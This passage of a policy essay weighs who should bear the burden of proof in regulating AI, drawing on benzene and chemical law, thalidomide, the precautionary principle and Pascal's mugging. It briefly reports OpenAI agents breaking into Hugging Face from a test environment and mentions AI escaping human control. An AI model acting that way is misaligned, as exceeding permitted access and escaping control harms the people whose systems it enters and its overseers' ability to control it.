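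### Where its holders stood in 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They argued that if they were right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They advised reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

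Their May 2026 essay treats the burden of proof as a matter of degree. A measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of making law. All three conditions would apply if a government used emergency powers to stop a company releasing a model because criminals might someday misuse it. Voluntary testing before release needs relatively little justification, and they accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They do not rule out precaution. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention and describe transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do.

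Two months later, Narayanan (2026) defended the same outlook in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but added a condition. He said it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. In 2025 the two had simply rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. This may be more a shift in emphasis than a change of mind, but Narayanan does name a development that would count against their view.

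That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, counts the bill's contents among "the most radical interventions ever proposed" in American legislation. Thierer has held since 2014 that restrictions should wait for evidence by default. If he and Thielman are right about the bill's reach, even a fairly relaxed version of that view would require its sponsors to present a great deal of evidence.

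Two other critics offered weaker support for the view. Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (R Street Institute, 2026) compared the AI warnings to the claim that the Mayan calendar foretold the end of the world in December 2012. The world did not end, but the people who believed that claim had not built what they feared, whereas some of those warning about AI have helped build it. Pethokoukis's *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026) traced the calls for a permanent ban to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. Some supporters of a ban may well feel that way, but their motives are not evidence about the technology.

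### The rule in American law

American regulators have worked under versions of this rule for decades, and two cases show how much depends on the details.

The first concerns benzene, an industrial chemical, also found in petrol, that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had good evidence that high exposures caused leukaemia, but little about exposures near ten parts per million. It relied on a general policy of treating every level of a cancer-causing substance as unsafe unless someone showed otherwise, and so setting the limit as low as industry could manage.

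In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that the agency first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour to be significant. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall complained that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

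The ruling put the burden of proof on the regulator, but the standard was not especially high. Stevens let the agency use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, so it could estimate the danger of low exposures from deaths at high ones. The agency did this and restored the limit of one part per million in 1987. Until then, employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much. Under a similar rule, AI regulators would not have to wait for a catastrophe, but they would need something from which to calculate the risk, such as the leukaemia deaths in the benzene case.

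The second case is worse for the evidence-first view, because the regulator needed evidence about a chemical before it could order tests. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could make a company test a chemical only after finding that it might present an unreasonable risk, or that it was used so widely that exposure could be substantial. The agency also had to show that existing data were inadequate. For many chemicals, finding out whether there might be a risk required the tests themselves. A federal appeals court eased the standard in 1988 by ruling that a "more-than-theoretical" suspicion of risk was enough, but the EPA still had to go through a long rule-making process each time. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began its reviews. After almost three decades, it had required tests on fewer than 200 of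 them, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The law also gave companies a reason not to test their own chemicals. If testing revealed a problem, the company had to report it, which gave the regulator the evidence it needed. Without tests, the company had nothing to report and its chemical stayed on sale.

Even abundant evidence was not always enough to keep a restriction in place. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later an appeals court overturned most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

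Congress rewrote the law in 2016, with support from the chemical industry's main trade association. The EPA can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding that there may be a risk. It must also decide on the safety of each new chemical before a company can start making it. Previously, a company could usually go ahead if the agency did nothing for 90 days. The agency no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome one available, but it must still find an unreasonable risk before it restricts a chemical already on the market.

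### Harms that leave no early evidence

The main objection to the evidence-first view is that some harms give no usable warning. The most convincing evidence that a technology can cause a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself, which the restriction should have prevented. An autumn 2024 article in Transformer acknowledges that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a bioweapon, but says that ideally nobody ever will.

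Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. Developers can fairly easily find and remove open insults about a group of people from a language model's output, but the model may still make subtler associations that are much harder to detect. A regulator who acts only on measured harms will focus on the insults. Casper and colleagues point out that a dam or an oil rig often works normally for years before it fails, so its safety record looks best just before the disaster. They also worry about industry's influence on the research. But they accept thin evidence as a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, and object mainly when people use it to postpone rules that would produce more evidence.

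One reply is that existing law already covers much of the gap. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* holds that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should apply to people who break the law with AI, and that legislators should add new laws only where these fall short. This is a good answer for fraud or discrimination, even if nobody has measured how common they are, because a victim can go to court without waiting for a new statute. The threat of a lawsuit also makes companies careful in advance. Existing law works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

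Resilience covers a different part of the gap. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials, and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find security flaws in their own systems. These measures are useful whether or not an attacker uses AI, so a government can justify them without settling how dangerous AI is. Their precedent is the early internet, where worms did billions of dollars of damage and the response was better software and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer. They admit that the transition was painful, and that the American government is bad at patient, coordinated work. Their May 2026 essay is about misuse, where the attacker is a person who still has to obtain materials or get into a particular system. It is harder to say what resilience would mean against an AI that escaped human control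 and was more capable than the people defending against it.

Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint may be the most promising reply, because it lets a capability count as the evidence. Transformer compares it to the "if-then commitments" in which some AI companies have promised to have certain protections in place once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to keep that advice from users and protect the model against theft. The restriction doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, and it applies only if the capability appears. But someone has to test models for the capability, and companies under competitive pressure may rush or skip the tests. A government that needed proof of danger before it could require testing would be in the position of the EPA before 2016.

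## The view that developers must show safety

People who hold the precautionary view want to change what happens while evidence about a danger is missing, as it often was for the EPA before 2016. Under the weak form, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay action. Under the strong form, the technology cannot go ahead until its developer produces the evidence.

### From Jonas to the European Commission

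The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the view much of its philosophical basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought older ethics dealt with actions whose effects were close and immediate, whereas modern technology can alter the whole planet for generations, with effects that reach further than anyone can predict. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that Jonas therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear". When forecasts differ, people should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe", even if the bad forecast is less likely, because Jonas thought nobody had the right to gamble with humanity. In a line quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he forbids making human existence "a stake in the hazards of action". He also expected heeded warnings to look foolish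 afterwards, and thought it unjust to mock the people who gave them.

One objection is that giving extra weight to forecasts of harm distorts people's beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual reply that a regulator can act as if something were dangerous without believing that it is. Toxicologists, for example, usually set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the human limit becomes 0.5, and toxicologists can set it there without believing that 0.6 would hurt anyone.

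Governments took up the idea in stages. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted a World Charter for Nature, with only the United States voting against. Under the charter, activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their possible harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which more than 175 countries signed, was milder. Under the declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

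In January 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. They wrote that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, must carry the burden of proof. Their statement was not binding, but people still cite it as the standard example of the strong form.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took a middle position in February 2000. It wanted precautionary measures to follow a scientific evaluation, be proportionate and remain open to revision. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the Commission would not judge proportionality by an economic cost-benefit analysis alone. The Commission accepted that producers already had to show safety where the law required approval in advance, as with medicines and pesticides. It was willing to extend this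 requirement to other products case by case, but not to make it a general rule.

### What the strong form changes

Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent, and a biologist has some reason to suspect it poisons fish. Under the Rio wording, the company can't defeat a restriction just by pointing out that the science is unsettled. But the regulator still has to make a case, and if nobody produces more evidence, the solvent goes on sale. Under the Wingspread wording, it stays off the market. So only the strong form reverses the burden of proof, while the weak form lowers the standard of proof and leaves the burden where the evidence-first view puts it.

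Even the strong form requires objectors to first give a reason for suspicion, because the Wingspread statement applies when an activity "raises threats of harm". This resembles the split burden in the law of self-defence.

The history of regulation suggests that not everybody complies with the weak form, although Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, dismisses it as trivial because he thinks everybody already does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have often used the absence of final proof to argue against regulating, even when there was already some evidence of harm. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when he told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof.

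### When to plan for the worst

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say exactly when precaution is rational. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Someone following maximin would choose the first option, because 6 is better than 5. They would do so even if the first scenario had a 99% chance of occurring, which would make the first option worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

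Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The first is that nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence. The second is that the people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The third is that the other options have outcomes those people could not accept, and the fourth is that these outcomes are realistic possibilities, not just conceivable ones. He thought that buying insurance fits this pattern, and that disputes about climate policy were really about whether the conditions held.

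With AI, too, critics and supporters of the extinction warnings often agree that nobody knows the probabilities, and hardly anyone finds extinction acceptable. They disagree about whether extinction is a realistic outcome. They should probably also argue more about the gains, since someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what advanced AI could add to present medicine. If people care that much about the gains, Gardiner's rule does not apply, however frightening the worst case is.

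*There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's whole project by describing several precautionary practices in navigation and arguing that no single rule captures them. That may well be right about ordinary caution, but Gardiner's conditions are still useful because they identify cases where planning for the worst would be unreasonable.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue for the strong form in a way that leaves much less room for weighing gains. They first distinguish recoverable harm from ruin, such as a gambler losing all his money and having nothing left to bet, or humanity going extinct.

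Their next premise is that small risks of ruin add up. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin is about 63% over 10,000 repetitions and more than 99% over 50,000. Each repetition looks as reasonable as the one before, so Taleb and colleagues think people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss. No finite benefit can outweigh that, so they reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks.

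Taleb and colleagues also argue that if an activity causes ruin, proof of this will come too late to be useful. Surviving so far is little evidence of safety, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Doubts about the scientific models do not help the developer's case either, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. They conclude that anyone proposing an activity with a suspected risk of global ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

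They restrict this to harms that could spread through a whole system. They would judge small-scale nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since an accident would stay fairly local. But they would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond control.

The premise about repetition holds only if the risk does not shrink quickly. If the chance of ruin started at 1 in 10,000 and halved with each release, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. A developer who learned enough from each release might reduce the risk that quickly, but somebody would have to check that this was happening.

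Treating the harm as infinite causes more trouble, because a ban on modified crops might also lead to ruin through some unlikely chain of famine and war. Allowing the crops and banning them would then both have an infinite expected loss, with no way to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, because life has survived billions of years of natural variation. That is sensible, but it requires someone to judge how small a probability is, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

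Taleb and colleagues also set a standard that is very hard to meet. They hold that only a very long history without harm counts for much, and a new product cannot have one. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified foods then on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones, but by this standard that finding would count for little.

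### Medicines and chemicals

Drug law applies a less demanding version of the strong form. In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It harmed an estimated 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with severely shortened arms and legs, before Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961.

The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. A 1938 law required companies to send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though they could start selling if the agency did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept objecting, first because she thought the data were weak and then also because she learned of reports that the drug damaged nerves in adults. She had held up the application for more than a year when doctors publicly linked thalidomide to birth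 defects. This is perhaps the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. Kelsey could block the drug without knowing what it would do to babies, because the company had to answer her questions about safety and was unable to.

In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. A company usually tests a drug on animals, then on 20 to 100 people, then on up to several hundred, and finally on 300 to 3,000. The FDA weighs the drug's harms against its benefits for a particular use, so the company does not have to show that it harms nobody. In 1998 the FDA even approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

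The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its properties and hazards. Larger quantities require more data, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess the chemical's safety. The rule applied even to chemicals already on sale, which had to be registered by 2018 at the latest. Because companies cannot sell a substance in the EU without the required data, REACH encourages testing, which the 1976 American law discouraged.

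But registration mostly requires companies to produce evidence, not to persuade anyone. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each file is complete but does not certify that the chemical is safe. It has to examine only a minimum share of the files closely, which the EU raised from 5% to 20% in 2020. Companies bear the full burden of proof only for a list of especially worrying substances, such as some that cause cancer. A company that wants to keep using one must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Authorities that want to restrict other chemicals must still show an unacceptable risk.

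### Applying the view to AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that AI developers carry the burden of proof, as the makers of "any other product or service" do. He says they must show that a system will be safe whatever it learns and however long people use it. He overstates the parallel, since most products go on sale without anyone's approval and their makers are liable for harm afterwards. Medicines are a better comparison because their makers must show evidence of safety before selling them.

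Yampolskiy admits that this is a very high standard. He compares it to showing that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, and thinks the best anyone can hope for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". That leaves it unclear which standard he would apply. If developers must prove safety in all circumstances and nobody can, the rule amounts to a ban, and it would be more honest to defend it as one. But almost any system could pass a test that required only a non-zero probability of safety.

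In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Hinton and his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Prohibition by default puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, though the statement does not say so explicitly. Bills that require official approval of AI models would also put the burden on developers.

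The demand for public support concerns consent rather than evidence, much like Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy. The demand for consensus is a standard of proof, but a vague one. A drug company knows roughly which trials it must run, whereas a developer could not tell from the statement which experiments would be enough or how many dissenting scientists would block the project.

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act. They base this on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Their case for a duty to take some action is stronger than their case for reversing the burden of proof, and they admit that reversal lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared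 river. It found that a precautionary approach might be relevant, but did not reverse the burden of proof.

A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste to report studies showing that it would do no harm. Druzin and colleagues would place a similar burden on AI developers, partly because developers hold most of the information about their own systems. That is a good reason to make developers produce evidence, but a weaker one for the group's further claim that no AI product should go on sale until its possible harms are "fully understood", a test that many approved medicines would fail. A rule about sales would also miss harm that occurs during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

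### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form is that it defeats itself, because regulation creates risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. A rule that forbids every step that might do serious harm therefore forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how hard it can be to identify the cautious choice. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover or die regardless. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5, the worst result of treating the lake is a loss of 17 and the worst result of leaving it alone is a loss of 12. Someone following maximin would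 therefore leave it alone. But treating the lake needlessly makes the loss 5 greater than it had to be, while leaving it alone when treatment would have worked makes the loss 7 greater. Someone who wants to minimise regret would therefore add the chemical.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. They say most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which rules out a precaution if the same version of the principle would also forbid it. Taleb and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that precaution would stop people crossing the road. They argue that a pedestrian's death does not end humanity, and that other people can learn from the mistake. Sunstein himself accepts a principle against catastrophe when nobody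 can assign probabilities.

These replies work well when only one choice could lead to catastrophe. With AI, people claim that both building it and holding back could. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is one example, and even Yampolskiy thinks a safe superintelligence might solve the other threats to human existence. Someone who accepts either claim can't settle the matter by appealing to precaution and has to compare the two dangers. A halt that bound every company would address Anthropic's worry about rivals, but not the argument that superintelligence might prevent some other disaster.

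### The cost of waiting

Making developers show safety also delays products that turn out to be safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that about 40 new drugs a year had reached the American market in the decade before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year afterwards. The law probably explains only part of this drop, because the decline began before 1962 and also happened in Britain.

In a 1985 article in the libertarian *Cato Journal*, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He estimated that the agency's greater strictness, compared with regulators abroad, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The range for deaths is very wide, but even its lower end is more than twice the higher figure for casualties prevented. Regulators also have a reason to err toward delay, since the victims of a bad drug can blame the agency that approved it,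 while people who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it exists.

However, Gieringer was comparing the FDA with foreign regulators that also required evidence before sale, so his figures are stronger evidence against slow decisions than against placing the burden of proof on companies. The FDA later made faster decisions while keeping the burden on companies. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let it hire more reviewers, and the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the quicker decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. A government can therefore avoid some of the harm that precaution causes by hiring enough people to read the evidence, although the trials themselves still take time.

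### Proving a negative

Critics also object that nobody can prove a technology will never cause harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misreading, because the developer only has to show safety up to a certain threshold. Aviation regulators, for example, require that any failure capable of destroying an aircraft be extremely improbable, which usually means no more than about once in a billion flying hours.

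How a developer can meet such a threshold depends on how low it is. If a drug caused a side effect in 1 of every 1,000 patients, a trial of 3,000 people would have only about a 5% chance of missing it, so a company that sees no cases can say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It can say much less about rarer side effects, some of which appear only once the drug is on sale. By the same arithmetic, aircraft makers would need three billion flying hours without a failure. They test the parts instead and calculate how often several would fail together.

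That method works because engineers understand how the parts of an aircraft fail. AI developers cannot yet explain in comparable detail why their models behave as they do, so a claim that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million would be hard to check. With a stated threshold, developers would at least know what they had to show. Neither Yampolskiy nor the October 2025 statement specifies this.

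Science alone also can't determine the threshold for acceptable risk. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar base precaution on modern societies' wish to avoid risks they find morally unacceptable. On that account, the public should have a say in how much risk from AI is acceptable. People can't opt out of the risk of extinction the way a patient can refuse an FDA-approved drug.

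## The view that larger dangers need less evidence

The precautionary view does not specify how safe a technology must be. People who hold the expected-loss view calculate the required level of safety from the harm that each kind of mistake would do.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs A, a missed warning costs M, and the danger is real with probability p. Taking precautions is a mistake only if the danger is not real, so the expected loss from that mistake is (1 − p) × A. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the danger is real, so the expected loss is p × M. Precautions are the better choice when

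p × M > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + M).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Legal Probabilism* applies the same reasoning to trials, where the false alarm is convicting an innocent person and the missed warning is acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Other English jurists chose different ratios. Matthew Hale's five to one gives a threshold of 83%, and John Fortescue's twenty to one gives 95%. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, find it odd that judges quote Blackstone but refuse to give jurors the number his ratio implies.

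Blackstone may instead have meant that courts should make ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. A 91% threshold does not guarantee that ratio, because the formula accounts only for how bad the mistakes are, and the number of mistakes also depends on which cases come to court. Pi and colleagues discuss an invented group of defendants for whom a 90% threshold would free 68 guilty people for each innocent person convicted.

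If a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Under this rule, people would act on 1,000 unrelated warnings that each had a 0.2% chance of being right, and about 998 would be false alarms. The safeguards would cost 1,000 in total and prevent an expected loss of 2,000. A good rule of this kind would therefore produce a list of past false alarms like the one Casado gave, though a bad rule would too.

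How much evidence it takes to reach the threshold depends on the prior probability. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a prior of one in a million. To think it more likely than not, they would need evidence about a million times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. To reach a 0.1% threshold for taking a modest precaution, they would need evidence only about a thousand times as likely. So Cantrill can be right that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, even if justifying the precaution can take a thousand times less evidence than justifying belief in the claim. Someone whose prior is already 1% needs no further evidence to take the precaution.

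### Inductive risk

In the philosophy of science, inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument about it in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question in those terms.

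The obvious objection is that this lets values into science. If moral views affect which hypotheses scientists accept, a scientist who distrusts the chemical industry and one who works for it could report different findings from the same data. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that scientists avoid this problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who reports the probability, instead of declaring the batch safe, lets the vet and the doctor each decide whether it is high enough.

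Rudner had anticipated this and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that his view faced serious difficulties and this might be one of the worst.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas shows that values can matter well before anyone calculates a probability. Her example is a set of liver slides from rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the slides for a study that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978, again for the EPA in 1980, and again for the paper industry in 1990, and they counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists of 1990 disagreed about some slides and settled them by majority vote. A pathologist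 who counts every borderline growth as cancer risks making dioxin look too dangerous, which leads to too much regulation, and one who counts none risks the opposite. A regulator who sees only the final count cannot undo that choice. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 recount.

Douglas wrote in 2009, in a line quoted in *Inductive Risk*, that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". She means the standard of proof, or how much evidence is enough. She holds that values can affect this standard but are not themselves evidence, so the fact that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone does not make it more likely.

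Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth attempting, even if nobody can achieve it fully, because it helps prevent people from counting the same caution twice. This happens when a researcher raises an estimate of the danger from 1% to 5% to be on the safe side, and an official then compares the 5% with a threshold that is low because the stakes are high.

### Price and Bengio on AI

The philosopher Huw Price, former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, applies this reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024). He thinks people overlook the principle because it lacks a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

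Price's main target is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The editorial called warnings of extinction "fearmongering" and suggested that they help technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies that *Nature* cannot have had the expertise to dismiss the concerns of scientists such as Stuart Russell, especially with the certainty that such high stakes require. He calls the dismissal "little short of reckless" and sees no reason not to work on both present and future risks.

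This reply works better against the editorial's tone than against its worry about attention. If talk of extinction distracts officials from people AI is already harming, that harm is part of the damage a false alarm does. But the distraction would have to be very large to justify silence about a danger to everyone, since discussion takes so little effort.

Price argues that the bar for setting the risk of extinction aside is "exceedingly high", though he does not argue that extinction is likely. His conclusion follows from the formula. If a 0.1% chance of danger is enough to justify a safeguard, anyone who wants to do without it must be more than 99.9% sure that the danger is not real. An AI scientist who is right about such questions 95% of the time has excellent judgement, but their word alone could not provide 99.9% certainty. Price is therefore sceptical of experts who dismiss the risk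 without allowing for the chance that they are wrong.

He calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. Strictly, the formula sets the standard of proof, and which side carries the burden depends on people's prior probability. If it is above the threshold, they should take the precaution unless a sceptic can lower the probability. If it is below, whoever gives the warning has to raise it.

Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how safe AI should be. There are roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

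The figure reflects how safe people expect an ordinary technology to be, but it does not come from the threshold formula. Counting only people alive today, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion amounts to 800 expected deaths. If expected deaths were all that mattered, a technology that would save far more than 800 lives could justify a higher risk. It is also unclear what in AI corresponds to a flight. If each release of a new model counts as one, 1,000 releases at that rate would carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000.

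In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio also thinks people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that many reassuring arguments are only intuitions, and adds that the people who make them cannot offer a reliable method for controlling even current AI systems, let alone a superintelligence.

Bengio also explains why developers who reason well might still set the wrong threshold. They receive much of the profit from AI, while the public bears most of the risk. Suppose again that a safeguard costs 1 and a catastrophe costs society 1,000, but that the company is worth 10 and can lose no more than that. Society's threshold is about 0.1%, while the company's is 1/11, or about 9%. If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the company could sensibly decline a safeguard that everyone else should want.

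But Bengio skips a step when he writes that decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle". Decision theory counts the benefits of going ahead as well as the dangers, and some versions of the principle do not. Elsewhere in the essay, Bengio does weigh the benefits, arguing that better control of AI may be worth a slightly later cure for cancer. That is an expected-loss argument, and its conclusion depends on how long the delay would be and how much safety it would add.

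### Pascal's mugging

If the required evidence falls as the possible harm grows, a large enough harm seems to require almost none. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger could and would keep any such promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and lose only one.

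Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, named the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. He worried that the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, because a few extra symbols can express a vastly larger number.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story with human extinction at stake. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly plague, and that the brewery needs the price of one more pint to finish a vaccine. The descendant gives this a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But if humanity survives, ten quadrillion people could live on earth in future, so buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. The stranger then points out that every action has some tiny chance of causing extinction. Driving to the shops, for example, might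 mean crashing into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Someone who applied this calculation to every decision would think about little except extinction.

The story also shows how much the threshold depends on what one counts as the loss. Ten quadrillion future lives are more than a million times the eight billion people alive now, so including them in M lowers the threshold by about the same factor, even though no one has learned anything new about the danger.

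Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He denies that the objection applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Bengio gives the same reply and cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%.

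This is a good answer for anyone who accepts figures of that size, because people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. It does not help persuade a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a billion, and who will reject "big bang, low bar" much as Pascal should have rejected the mugger's offer.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of repairing the formula has a drawback, including ignoring probabilities below some cutoff. They imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10<sup>21</sup>,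 and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every swap. Stopping means holding that, at some point, no increase in the prize could make up for a tiny drop in probability, which they call timid. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They argue that the same problem arises for losses.

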